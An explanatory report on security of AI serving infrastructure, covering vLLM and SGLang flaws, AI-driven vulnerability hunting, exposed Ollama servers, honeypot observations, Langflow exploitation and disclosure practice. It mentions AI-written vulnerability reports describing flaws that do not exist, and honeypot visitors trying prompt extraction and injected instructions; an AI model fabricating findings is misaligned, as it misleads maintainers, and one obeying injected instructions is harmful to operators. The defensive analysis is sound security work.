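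A project can fix a flaw and leave an equivalent one elsewhere in its code. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package* describes such a case in vLLM. The project had published three advisories about requests that made the server fetch forbidden web addresses or local files, and had added checks to the code that normally fetches pictures and sound. But the code for one model, MiMo-V2-Omni, fetched them itself without the checks, a flaw that readers of the earlier advisories would have known to look for.

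### What the laboratories have found

The most capable models have searched far more code than InfraScope has. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company considered too dangerous to release at the time. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after a month the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity.

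Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. By late May, reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They judged 90.6% to be real but only 62.4% to be both real and high or critical, which is the more useful figure for deciding what to repair first.

These results provide little information about AI software itself. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of its findings, but names a project only after the period for private repair has ended. On 2 November the named projects included Linux, OpenSSL and the web server nginx, but no deep learning framework or inference engine. Most of the 7,349 entries in its ledger were still anonymous, so Claude may have found flaws in PyTorch or vLLM even though neither was on the public list.

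AI systems run on several of the named projects. One is runc, which starts containers. A malicious container image could use a flaw in runc to write to the host's files. Another is Firecracker, which runs lightweight virtual machines. A flaw in Firecracker could cause writes outside the permitted memory on the host, although Wiz had recommended virtual machines as a stronger barrier than containers after it escaped from NVIDIA's toolkit.

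OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* (November 2026) describes one automated run on the Linux kernel that confirmed 948 vulnerabilities and wrote patches for them, at a cost of $1.2 million, or about $1,270 each. All 948 were local privilege escalations, which let someone who can already run an ordinary program on a machine take it over. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) reports that the system identified 1,724 flaws and exploited 948 of them.

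For an AI operator, such a flaw matters mainly as the second step of an attack. A malicious model file might first give an attacker control of the inference engine, which a careful operator runs with few privileges. A kernel flaw could then give the attacker access to the rest of the server, including other customers' data. A web shop running on the same version of Linux faces the same risk from a kernel flaw.

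*Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, describes an agent that works out rules a program should obey and tests them on many inputs. One rule might be that sorting a list twice gives the same result as sorting it once. The agent found bugs in NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, three numerical packages that much AI software uses, and developers have fixed several of them. However, a wrong result in a numerical function is not necessarily a vulnerability.

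Published records don't always show whether a model found a flaw. OSV (2026), a public vulnerability database, credits "bugbunny.ai" with reporting CVE-2026-22807, which let a malicious model repository run code while vLLM was starting. The name suggests an automated search, but it is weak evidence of one. For the AI-specific layers, InfraScope's experiment is therefore more informative than the laboratories' much larger totals.

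### Better models or bigger budgets?

Anthropic sells the model it was praising, so an outside assessment is useful. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the independent research group Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence in June. It distinguished finding a flaw from writing an exploit, the input or program that takes advantage of the flaw, because people often confuse the two abilities.

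Mythos Preview showed a clear gain in writing exploits. Epoch AI combined about 15 cybersecurity tests into one index and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months.

Models' ability to find flaws was harder to judge because they had already mastered every good test, so Epoch AI instead counted published vulnerabilities of high or critical severity from 21 organisations. In May 2026 the count was 3.6 times its 2025 level. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models, so people were also searching much harder. If the 21 organisations had spent four times as much on searching, they would have found slightly fewer flaws per dollar than before.

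Earlier models were already good at finding flaws. *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (Axios, February 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source libraries with little or no prompting. While testing the newer Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. The comparison would be better evidence of improvement between the models if Mozilla had given both the same version of the browser and the same budget.

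OpenAI later reported that stronger models find more vulnerabilities. That makes it less likely that spending alone explains the rise, though the important number is still how many more they find on a fixed budget. According to Epoch AI's summary of the partners' reports, Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, but the model did not find any entirely new classes of vulnerability.

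### False reports

Most maintainers of open-source software have no team of reviewers to filter AI-written vulnerability reports. Ding, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment*, survey reports that read well but describe flaws that don't exist. Some mention functions that aren't in the program, or a sequence of steps that the program could never take. Others present an already repaired flaw as new. If the developers fixed it without publishing an advisory, a maintainer may find no public record to refute the claim.

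The best-known case is curl, a program and library for transferring data. By mid-2025, about 20% of the reports to its reward scheme were worthless and written by AI, and only about 5% described a real vulnerability. The rest were neither, so AI was not the only source of bad reports. The project announced in January 2026 that it would end the scheme to remove the incentive for sending bad reports.

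Mythos Preview later searched curl too and reported five vulnerabilities, of which one was real and of low severity. That rate of one in five is far below the 94.2% on Anthropic's dashboard for all reviewed findings. However, the share of correct reports depends on how many flaws are left to find, and curl's maintainers had already used several AI scanners.

Suppose a model examines 10,000 functions, finds half of the flawed ones, and wrongly reports one in every 1,000 sound ones:

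| Flawed functions | Correct reports | False reports | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | about 10 | 91% |
| 2 | 1 | about 10 | 9% |

The model is equally good in both rows, but its reports become less worth reading as a project repairs its code, and the project's maintainers will notice this first.

For its 94.2% figure, Anthropic counted real flaws as correct findings even if somebody had already reported them or the maintainers were unlikely to fix them because they fell outside what the maintainers try to protect against. The figure covers only findings that security firms reviewed. Of the 5,087 reports that Anthropic had sent to maintainers by November, 3,225 (63%) had gone out without this review and might include false ones. Some maintainers had asked for unreviewed reports, while others had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

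Requiring a working demonstration with each report removes most invented flaws, and Epoch AI thinks this is partly why Mythos Preview produces fewer false reports than older models. The requirement would not have removed InfraScope's mistake about the notebook. Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code* (2026) concludes that finding flaws is now easy to do in parallel, and that most of the time goes to checking, sorting and repairing them.

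### What a proof adds

Searching for flaws can't show that none are left. There are more than 10²⁴⁰ different 100-byte files, so no fuzzer can try them all. A proof can cover all of them by dividing them into cases. For example, a programmer might add a check to a function that reads the third dimension of an array, so that it returns an error before the read if the array has fewer than three dimensions. If the array has fewer than three, the function stops before the read, and if it has at least three, the third dimension exists. Every array falls into one of these two cases, so the function never reads a missing dimension.

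Proofs about real programs have thousands of steps, and people make mistakes in long proofs. In a machine-checked proof, a small program called a proof checker confirms that every step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes writing proofs an excellent task for language models, because if a model invents a step, the checker rejects it and the model tries again. By contrast, a maintainer can spend an afternoon checking an invented step in a vulnerability report.

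The checker can't detect that a proof is about the wrong property. A server could be proven never to crash and still show one customer another's messages. People therefore have to read the statement that the model proved, but not the proof, which may be far too long to read.

### The proofs of 123 libraries

Proofs about software used to take a great deal of labor. The standard example is seL4, a small operating system kernel. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 for each line of code. Language models first helped with individual proof steps. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found that Claude Code could complete many complex steps but still needed a human "project manager".

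In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specialises in such proofs, reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing widely used software, and already had small test programs that pass a file of arbitrary bytes to the library. A fuzzer runs such a program on many files, whereas Claude had to prove that no file could make it fail. In the process, Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

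According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs, about two per library. They show that each program, given any input smaller than 64 megabytes, exits normally without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They do not cover parts of a library that the test programs never call.

The proofs cover code compiled for RISC-V processors and running in a mathematical model of Linux. Because the code is already compiled, the compiler can't introduce a mistake afterwards. But most AI servers use other processors, for which the compiler produces different code. The RISC-V proof is good evidence that the source code is sound, but it doesn't prove that the program on those servers is. The test programs also do only one thing at a time, so the proofs don't cover race conditions.

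*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the total length of the proofs in its title. At the seL4 project's rate, writing that many lines would have taken 18,000 person-years. This is only a rough comparison, because a model has little reason to keep a proof short. The seL4 team also proved much more about its code, showing that the kernel does what its specification requires. A library that never crashed but always returned the wrong answer could pass Claude's test. Even so, almost no organisation could have produced proofs for 123 libraries a few years ago.

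### Which parts of an AI stack could have such proofs?

The best candidates for a proof of memory safety are programs that read files from untrusted sources. Like the libraries in Claude's experiment, they take a sequence of bytes, usually process it in order, and should never write outside their own memory. Image decoders, the code that reads GGUF files and the restricted loader in PyTorch are examples. Such a proof would have ruled out the overflow in FFmpeg's JPEG 2000 decoder that exposed vLLM's video servers, but it would not have stopped a loader from calling a harmful function that the programmer had permitted, because that call does not violate memory safety.

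*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends starting with widely used programs of fewer than 200,000 lines, as long as there is a plan to get people to use the verified version. PyTorch's native code is four times that limit, but a single file reader inside it is short enough.

An inference engine's cache is harder to prove correct. The property is easy to state: two requests may share a block only if their text up to that point and their cache salt are identical. But vLLM handles many requests at once and is written mostly in Python, and its developers change the code dozens of times a day. Each relevant change would need a new proof. A tiny engine like Nano-vLLM would be a more realistic place to start.

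The published work is even further from covering GPU code. GitLab lists a vLLM flaw in which a number in a GPU routine grew too large for its storage, which could put part of one user's output in another user's answer. This is more direct evidence of a leak between customers than the disputed CVE that GRIEF found. A proof could in principle show that the number always fits, but it would need a mathematical model of the GPU. A proof that the program never crashes might not rule out the flaw, because the wrong memory position can still be one that the engine is allowed to use.

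Nobody can yet write down the property to prove for prompt injection. "The model ignores instructions from strangers" is not a precise statement about weights and tokens, and a recruiter's system has to take some account of what candidates write. However, programmers could prove properties of the code around the model. For example, they could prove that an agent never sends email to an address outside an approved list, for every possible output of the model, even when a prompt injection succeeds.

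## Attacks and failures in systems in use

A flaw does no harm until somebody reaches the software that contains it. Researchers scan the internet for AI servers that strangers can reach, and set up decoys that record what strangers do. Most of what outsiders know about attacks on real organisations comes from government lists and the few accounts that the organisations publish.

### Counting servers from outside

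Search engines such as Shodan, Censys and FOFA continually connect to internet addresses and store the replies, which researchers can search for a program's fingerprint. Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer, normally listens on port 11434 and replies "Ollama is running". By default it accepts connections only from the same machine, but changing one setting opens it to the network, and it doesn't require a password.

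Published counts of Ollama servers range from 1,139 to 384,588, mainly because the researchers counted different things. Hou, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, found 155,423 entries in FOFA in April 2025 and later sent requests to all of them, but only 22,831 responded. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with Censys, recorded 175,108 different hosts over 293 days. Of these, 36% appeared only once, while about 23,000 accounted for most of the sightings. In February 2026, LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) counted 12,269 servers that required no login.

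The number of Ollama servers that a stranger could use on a given day is therefore probably in the low tens of thousands. The larger totals include many addresses that are no longer active, and they may count one computer several times because home internet connections often change address.

Growth figures can also reflect better detection. The insecurestack blog post *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* reports that Cisco's Shodan search found 1,139 Ollama servers in September 2025 and that the same search returned over 25,000 in April 2026. The post says that Shodan has become better at recognising Ollama, but that this can't explain a 22-fold rise. Better recognition probably does explain much of the rise, because many servers were already online before Cisco's search. Almost 23,000 of those that the search engine FOFA had listed by April 2025, five months earlier, later responded when Hou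 and colleagues contacted them.

Their total of 320,102 services, covering 15 programs, also needs care. It includes 24,531 Jupyter notebooks, which people use for all kinds of programming. Another 6,206 entries share the domain nellasushi.es and two internet addresses. Of these, 3,192 are labelled as ComfyUI, an image-generation program, and they make up a fifth of all ComfyUI entries. The researchers suspect automated hosting, and the 6,206 entries are unlikely to be thousands of separate machines.

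### Which servers are open?

*Exploring and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities in Self-Hosted LLM Services* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contains the most recent survey that also tested the servers, dating from August 2025. The team, which is different from the two Liu groups above, searched FOFA for 16 platforms, kept the targets that were still running, removed duplicates, and sent each one a set of requests. They report that 54.1% responded and that 75% of those required no authentication.

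The 75% is much too high as an estimate of open servers. The survey counted a target as "exploitable" if any request brought back valid content without an error message, and it accepted a sign-in page as valid content. For five platforms, the researchers went further and checked whether a particular attack was possible:

| Platform | Live targets | "Exploitable" in the first test | Open in the closer test |
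|---|---|---|---|
| Dify | 6,136 | 5,062 | 0 |
| Open WebUI | 5,896 | 4,181 | 35 |
| SillyTavern | 4,181 | 210 | 34 |
| Ollama | 1,811 | 421 | 417 |
| AnythingLLM | 1,047 | 173 | 48 |

The closer test checked whether a stranger could enter the web interface without logging in or, for Ollama, whether the server offered every operation needed to replace a model with a doctored copy. Under this test, the share of live targets that looked open across the five platforms fell from 53% to 3%. Most of the targets that still looked open were Ollama servers. About a quarter of all live Ollama servers were open.

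Of Dify's live servers, 358 also exposed their database port, and 217 of those accepted the default password, which anyone can read in Dify's source code. The database holds user accounts and conversations. One could blame the operators for not changing the password or the developers for supplying it. Under the CVE Program's rules, numbering authorities should count insecure defaults as vulnerabilities, which suggests that the developers are more responsible.

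The preprint *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) reported that 80% of a sample of 384 Ollama servers responded without authentication. In the published version, Hou and colleagues lowered the rate to 14.7% for all 155,423 entries, having found that many replies were stock text with no real content. Only 0.19% generated text on request, though this figure may be too low because a server normally generates text only if the request names a model it has installed.

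A reachable server may be fully patched, or its owner may have meant to share it. But even a reachable Ollama server with no known flaws will process strangers' requests, and its owner pays for the electricity.

SentinelLABS considers tool calling the most serious risk, because a server with tools can carry out privileged operations, and one without a login would do so for anyone who connects. It found that 48% of the hosts advertised tool calling. This label shows only that the installed model can write tool calls, not that the host has software to run them, though SC Media's *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers widespread* described it as functionality "allowing code execution".

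The scans provide little information about the engines whose flaws researchers have studied most closely. Hou and colleagues got responses from 19 of the 6,077 entries for vLLM, and the August survey found six live vLLM targets, none of which responded. Neither survey covered SGLang. Many such engines presumably sit behind a web application, where a scan can't detect them but a customer's request may still reach them.

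### What visitors do to a decoy

A honeypot is a decoy server with no real users, so anyone who connects is there by mistake, out of curiosity or with bad intent. Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) ran four honeypots that imitated Ollama servers from 29 June to 20 September 2026 and describe them in *OllamaDrama*. None of the four ran a model, but the two more elaborate ones could repeat a word or do simple sums. Those two also paused for almost a minute when a visitor asked for a model that was supposedly not loaded yet.

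The decoys recorded 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses. Of these, 79% were only queries about which models or which version the server had. Another 19% were attempts to use a model, mostly with questions such as "What is 7 multiplied by 8?", probably to find out whether a working model was there. About 1% were attempts to download, create, upload or delete models. The total mostly reflects repeated requests from the same addresses, one of which sent 63,690 requests to a single decoy.

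Elzer and colleagues define attacks as attempts to exploit the server or manipulate the model, including mild ones such as asking the model to translate its instructions into French. They exclude ordinary scanning because legitimate researchers scan too. In the clearest attempts, attackers entered a file path or web address in place of a model's name, hoping the server would open it. Some paths led to the files where cloud passwords and login keys are usually stored. There were about 100 of these requests, or one in 3,000. Other visitors tried to install cryptocurrency-mining software, and 27 requests inserted an appeal for bitcoin donations into a model's instructions.

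Even a rate of one in 3,000 matters, because an attacker needs only one request that works. The decoys can't measure how many requests would have worked on a real server.

*InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) describes a decoy that imitates 14 services, including the gateway LiteLLM. LiteLLM has a function that tests the connection to an outside tool, and vulnerable versions run whatever program is named in the test request. Visitors from three sources used the imitated function to send the decoy a program that collects cloud credentials, and the decoy saved the program without running it. At the time, the attack matched no single known CVE, so a scanner that looked only for published flaws would have missed it.

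They also warn that logging the wrong visitor addresses could spoil many such studies. Decoys often run in containers, and the usual network setup replaces every visitor's address with that of the container's gateway. The log then looks complete, although every entry has the same wrong address.

### Twenty hours

The best measured case in 2026 of attackers exploiting a published flaw in AI software involves Langflow, a tool for building agents. *U.S. CISA adds a Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog* (Paganini, 2026) describes the flaw, CVE-2026-33017. Langflow lets visitors run certain published workflows without logging in. The route that runs them also accepted workflows supplied by visitors and ran any Python code they contained without a sandbox. The flaw had a severity score of 9.3 and affected versions before 1.9.0.

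According to Particle.news' *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow RCE to KEV, Sets April 8 Deadline*, the security companies Endor Labs and Sysdig reported that attackers were exploiting the Langflow flaw, not just scanning for it, about 20 hours after the advisory appeared. Nobody had published a working exploit, so the attackers probably wrote their own from the advisory. They then took configuration and database files containing access keys, which may open other systems long after the operator has repaired Langflow.

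Twenty hours is a single measurement and can't be taken as the typical delay. In the summer of 2026, visitors to the Ollama decoys were still trying a file-path flaw from 2024. Operators have to expect both attackers who read advisories on the day they come out and attackers who try old flaws indiscriminately.

### Flaws that CISA confirms as exploited

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that it has evidence somebody has exploited. At least four of its 2026 entries are for AI software, and all four are for Langflow:

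- **March:** CVE-2026-33017, the flaw just described.
- **May:** CVE-2025-34291, a failure to check which website a request comes from, with a score of 9.4 (GajShield's *CISA Adds Exploited Langflow and Trend Micro Apex One Vulnerabilities to KEV*).
- **July:** CVE-2026-55255 (ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Four Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities in Adobe ColdFusion, Joomla, and Langflow* (2026)).
- **August:** CVE-2026-9198, another way to run code without logging in (ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026)).

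CISA had already listed a Langflow flaw in May 2025, so the total is five. The August flaw affects versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0, so an operator who had upgraded to 1.9.0 in the spring was still exposed to it.

Dong and colleagues collected 251 vulnerabilities disclosed in AI infrastructure since January 2024. The five flaws on CISA's list equal about 2% of that number. The two lists cover different projects and dates, so the comparison gives only an order of magnitude, but it suggests that attackers are known to have used a small fraction of the published flaws. The true fraction could be higher, because CISA adds a flaw only when there is reliable evidence of exploitation, and many victims never find out how an attacker got in.

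The catalogue also omits attacks on servers that their owners left open, such as Ollama servers, because an entry needs a CVE number and a clear remedy. Ray, a program that spreads AI work over many machines, is a borderline case. Hammouchi and Lenzini note that its dashboard has no login by design and that, according to its documentation, a firewall should keep strangers out. Attackers exploited Ray clusters without such a firewall in a campaign called ShadowRay. The weakness has a CVE number, but one could equally say that the software worked as documented.

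### The ChatGPT leak of March 2023

The best-known failure in a hosted AI product was a data leak that involved no attacker. On 20 March 2023 OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users could see the titles of other people's conversations. In a report published four days later, OpenAI traced the leak to redis-py, an open-source library that connects Python programs to Redis, a fast store for frequently used data. ChatGPT kept user information in Redis to avoid querying its main database for every request.

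ChatGPT's server held a pool of connections to Redis and reused them for different users. Each connection worked like a pair of queues, one for requests and one for replies. The leak happened like this, with invented names:

1. The server sends a request for Anna's data over one of the connections.
2. It cancels the request before collecting the reply.
3. The connection goes back to the pool with Anna's reply still in the queue.
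4. The server uses the same connection for Ben, and takes the first reply in the queue, which is Anna's.

Usually the leftover reply was the wrong type, and Ben got an error message. If it was the right type, ChatGPT accepted it as his. At 1 a.m. Pacific time that day, OpenAI had changed its server in a way that caused many more cancellations and therefore many more corrupted connections.

Besides titles, some users may have seen the first message of a stranger's new conversation. For 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour window, the bug may also have exposed their name, email address, payment address, and the last four digits and expiry date of their credit card. Full card numbers did not leak. OpenAI worked with the library's maintainers on a fix and added a check that data from Redis belongs to the user who requested it. The maintainers' first fix was incomplete,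 which led to a second CVE.

The failure was in the web application and one of its dependencies, far above the model and the GPU in the software stack. Any online shop that used the library in the same way could have shown one customer another's address. The failure resembles the mix-ups between users that Zhao and colleagues later looked for in inference engines, except that Ben could see at once that the titles were not his.

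### Stolen keys to a chatbot

In August 2025, attackers copied data from hundreds of companies through Drift, Salesloft's AI chatbot for company websites. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. Drift held OAuth tokens for these connections, which are credentials that let one program use another on somebody's behalf. Salesloft reported that an intruder had access to its GitHub account between March and June, later got into Drift's cloud systems, and took the tokens.

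Cloudflare, which runs a large network for websites, published its own account of the damage on 2 September. The intruder first explored its Salesforce system on 9 August and took data between 12 and 17 August. The stolen data was the text of support cases, including customers' contact details and anything they had pasted into a message. Cloudflare searched this text for secrets, found 104 of its own access tokens, and replaced them all. It saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

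In their accounts, neither company blames a flaw in the chatbot's code. The failure was in the web application's store of credentials, and the thief did not need to trick a model. Cloudflare could have patched all the software it ran and still lost the data, because the credentials were on another company's machines.

### Code, open servers and credentials

Servers without a login and exposed credentials almost certainly give attackers more openings than flaws in code do. The scans found hundreds of Ollama servers in a modest sample that would accept commands from anyone, whereas CISA's confirmed exploits of AI software all involve a single product. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), which describes a scanner for AI systems, likewise finds that AI components are exposed mainly through missing authentication and leaked credentials or settings.

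A stranger who borrows an open Ollama server uses some of the owner's electricity and slows down the owner's own work. Through Langflow, an attacker who runs code can take every key on the machine. Nobody has added up the losses from either kind of attack, so any claim about which has done more damage would be a guess.

An attack can also have several causes. The Langflow attackers needed both the flaw and a server that strangers could reach. They then stole credentials, as did the attackers behind the poisoned LiteLLM packages. Hammouchi and Lenzini give a similar example from Ollama, where a file-path flaw became exploitable from anywhere because the recommended setup for several users opens the program to the whole network. A login or firewall in front of the server would have stopped strangers in both the Langflow and Ollama cases, even if nobody had found the flaw. It would not have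 helped Cloudflare's customers or prevented the ChatGPT leak.

### What outsiders don't see

Scans mostly find servers run by hobbyists, universities and small firms. Liu and colleagues point out that larger companies usually keep their AI services behind firewalls or on private networks. More than half of the hosts that SentinelLABS saw were on telephone and cable companies' networks, which include home connections, and the most common models were small enough to run on a desktop computer. These results can't be applied to the servers of OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

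Those companies publish little about incidents in their own systems. OpenAI's account of the ChatGPT leak is unusually detailed, but OpenAI published it after users had already posted screenshots of strangers' conversation titles. A company has much less reason to describe a failure that no customer noticed, so the shortage of such reports is weak evidence that leaks between users are rare.

Security companies publish more, but they choose what to publish, and many sell protection against the danger they describe. Their figures can be accurate and still mislead. One study reported both 175,000 hosts and 23,000 hosts that stay online, and the larger number makes a better headline. Academic decoys partly correct for this because they record routine visits as well as alarming ones. Elzer and colleagues have released their data with the visitors' addresses disguised, so anyone can check what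 the decoys recorded.

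## How flaws are reported, published and repaired

Most of the software flaws that outsiders know about became public because somebody found one, told the developers and later published it. Security researchers call the usual procedure coordinated disclosure: the finder reports the flaw privately, and nobody publishes the details until the developers have had time to repair it. If all goes well, the steps are as follows:

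1. The finder tells the developers privately how to trigger the flaw. vLLM's *Security Policy* directs people to a private form for this.
2. The developers check whether the flaw is real and how serious it is. vLLM has a vulnerability management team, which considers the affected versions, the common default settings and how people use the software.
3. A numbering authority reserves a CVE number, with no public details yet.
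4. The developers write and test a repair. In an open-source project they have to be discreet, because anyone can read a proposed change and work out what it is for.
5. The developers release the new version and publish an advisory at about the same time.
6. Companies that include the software in their own products update those products, and operators install the new version.

While a flaw is kept secret, operators keep running the faulty version without knowing it, so finders usually set a deadline. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) cites researchers who found a way to extract training data from ChatGPT, told OpenAI, and waited 90 days before publishing. If the developers don't answer, the finder can turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which contacts them again and normally publishes after 45 days whether or not a repair exists.

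### Ten flaws in SGLang

CERT/CC published three notes on SGLang between April and July 2026. Together they cover ten vulnerabilities, none of which had a patch at the time.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 March | Antiproof, a security group, reports four flaws to SGLang's maintainers |
| 11 March | Another company, Orca Security, publishes one of the four, which it had found independently |
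| 2 April | CERT/CC notifies SGLang of Antiproof's other three |
| 7 April | CERT/CC reserves CVE-2026-5760, the flaw that lets a model file's chat template run code |
| 20 April | CERT/CC publishes CVE-2026-5760 without having had a reply |
| 18 May | CERT/CC publishes Antiproof's three, again without a reply |
| 30 July | CERT/CC publishes six more and calls its attempts at coordination unsuccessful |

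The maintainers had 69 days between Antiproof's report and the May note, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026). CERT/CC had waited 46 days before publishing the note. For CVE-2026-5760, the public dates show that the number was reserved 13 days before publication, but not when anyone first wrote to the maintainers.

A project that does not answer a report may still repair the flaw. CVE Program's *CVE-2026-5760* (2026), last updated nine days after publication, links to a pull request, a proposed change to SGLang's code. The change is presumably a repair, but it protects nobody until the maintainers accept and release it. The record identifies the affected version by a single snapshot of the code, which gives operators little help in finding a safe release. GitLab's *CVE-2026-10300* (2026), on a flaw that lets a remote request stop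 part of the server, stated that the repair was still awaiting acceptance.

Other records are more favourable to SGLang's maintainers. They had apparently repaired an earlier flaw, CVE-2026-3060, which OSV (2026) links to both a code change and release 0.5.10. By July they had also begun to replace pickle, the format behind several of the ten flaws. Finders often go to a coordinator only after direct contact has failed, so CERT/CC's notes probably cover the cases a project handled worst. The evidence supports a fairly narrow criticism of the maintainers, who did some security work but did not answer the people trying to coordinate it with them.

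CERT/CC's July note links to six advisory pages in SGLang's own repository, so the reports had probably reached the right place despite the silence.

Publishing a flaw without a patch helps attackers as well as operators. The record of CVE-2026-5760 links to the finder's working demonstration, and the US agency CISA noted on the day of publication that such a demonstration existed. As a workaround, operators could edit SGLang's code or restrict access to the server.

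But keeping quiet would not necessarily have been safer. Antiproof and Orca independently found the same flaw within a short time of each other, and an attacker could have found it too. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but it is likely to happen more often now that an automated search for variants of a known flaw costs a few dollars.

Even a coordinated notice can get details wrong. CERT/CC says that one of the three flaws is open to the internet by default because SGLang's scheduler accepts connections from any network. Antiproof says that the scheduler accepts connections only from the same machine by default, so operators were exposed only if they changed that setting, as every serving example in the official installation guide does. Both organizations agree that the operator must also have turned on the mode for generating pictures and video.

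### A setting that vLLM repaired three times

vLLM's maintainers answer reports and publish repairs, but they have had to repair one safety setting repeatedly. Some model repositories contain Python code as well as weights, usually because the model has an unusual design. An operator who sets `trust_remote_code` to false is telling vLLM not to run that code. In three separate disclosures, vLLM could run it anyway.

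The first two flaws were CVE-2025-66448 and CVE-2026-22807. The third was in two files that load particular models. Rapid7 names the models as NemotronVL and KimiK25 and describes the flaw as an incomplete fix for the first two. In simplified form, the files should have contained a line like the first one below, but contained something like the second:

`load(part, trust_remote_code=operators_choice)`

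`load(part, trust_remote_code=True)`

Each file that loads part of a model makes its own call of this kind, so correcting one call has no effect on the others. vLLM supports many models, so the same mistake can occur in many places. A text search for the second form would have found both files in seconds. A more lasting repair would be to send every such call through one shared function that reads the operator's choice and that individual files can't override. The project could also add a nightly test that turns the setting off, loads a repository containing harmless code, and fails if the code runs.

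Careful operators who set `trust_remote_code` to false were most at risk, because they may have felt free to try a stranger's model. Those who set it to true knew that a model's code would run and may have isolated the server accordingly.

### One flaw with two numbers

The third flaw appears to have two CVE numbers. NVD, the US government's National Vulnerability Database, lists CVE-2026-27893, in which two model files hardcode the setting to true in versions from 0.10.1 until the repair in 0.18.0. Rapid7 lists CVE-2026-4944, in which two named model files do the same in version 0.14.1. That version is within NVD's range, and the mistake, the number of files and the consequence all match. The two entries almost certainly describe the same flaw, but NVD does not name the files, so confirming this would require comparing the code changes.

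The CVE rules forbid giving one vulnerability two numbers, as Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, note. Duplicates can still arise if two people report a flaw to different numbering authorities. The effect on any count is considerable:

| What somebody counts | Result |
|---|---|
| CVE numbers | 4 |
| Separate flaws disclosed | 3 |
| Safety settings that failed | 1 |

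Counting CVE numbers would overstate the number of flaws by a third. A study could instead group them by cause and reasonably report a single design problem, which would be more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on the setting.

The NVD entry also shows how slowly information can reach operators after a repair. GitHub supplied the record on 26 March 2026, when vLLM 0.18.0 already contained the fix. Red Hat, which sells products that include vLLM, changed one product in the record from affected to unaffected on 8 July and added the numbers of its repaired builds on 14 July. Those numbers look like Unix timestamps, which count seconds since 1970. If they are, Red Hat made the repaired builds of its AI Inference Server on 8 April and 19 May, 13 and 54 days after GitHub supplied the record.

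In early July the record still listed these product lines as affected without exception. A scanner relying on it would have flagged servers that Red Hat's customers had repaired weeks before. NVD warns that details it added to the record may need correcting because others have since changed the record. One entry can't show how well the database works in general, but many organisations depend on it. According to Spring and colleagues, when US government rules require agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean "in the NVD".

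### Which reports do AI companies accept?

The first step in reporting a flaw is finding somewhere to send the report. Piao, Li and Woods studied this step in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, using 264 companies from the market-research firm Gartner's lists of AI products. They looked for each company's reporting policy in the standard file that websites use for security contacts, on the main bug bounty platforms (which pay finders on behalf of companies), and through web searches.

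Of the 264 AI companies, 96 (36%) had no public channel for reports. About 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying, and 21 companies (8%) gave only a contact address. The researchers compare the 64% of AI companies that have some channel with the 72% of Fortune 100 companies that run bug bounties. Counting only bug bounties for both groups widens the gap from 8 percentage points to about 32. However, many of the AI companies are young, and the Fortune 100 are among the largest companies in the United States.

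Only 48 of the companies mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The researchers divided the relevant text into 422 passages and labelled each by theme. Two of them independently labelled a random 100, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, which indicates strong agreement, and one then labelled the rest. The policies accepted or excluded the main kinds of flaw this many times:

| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
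|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by questioning it) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning (tampering with training data) | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

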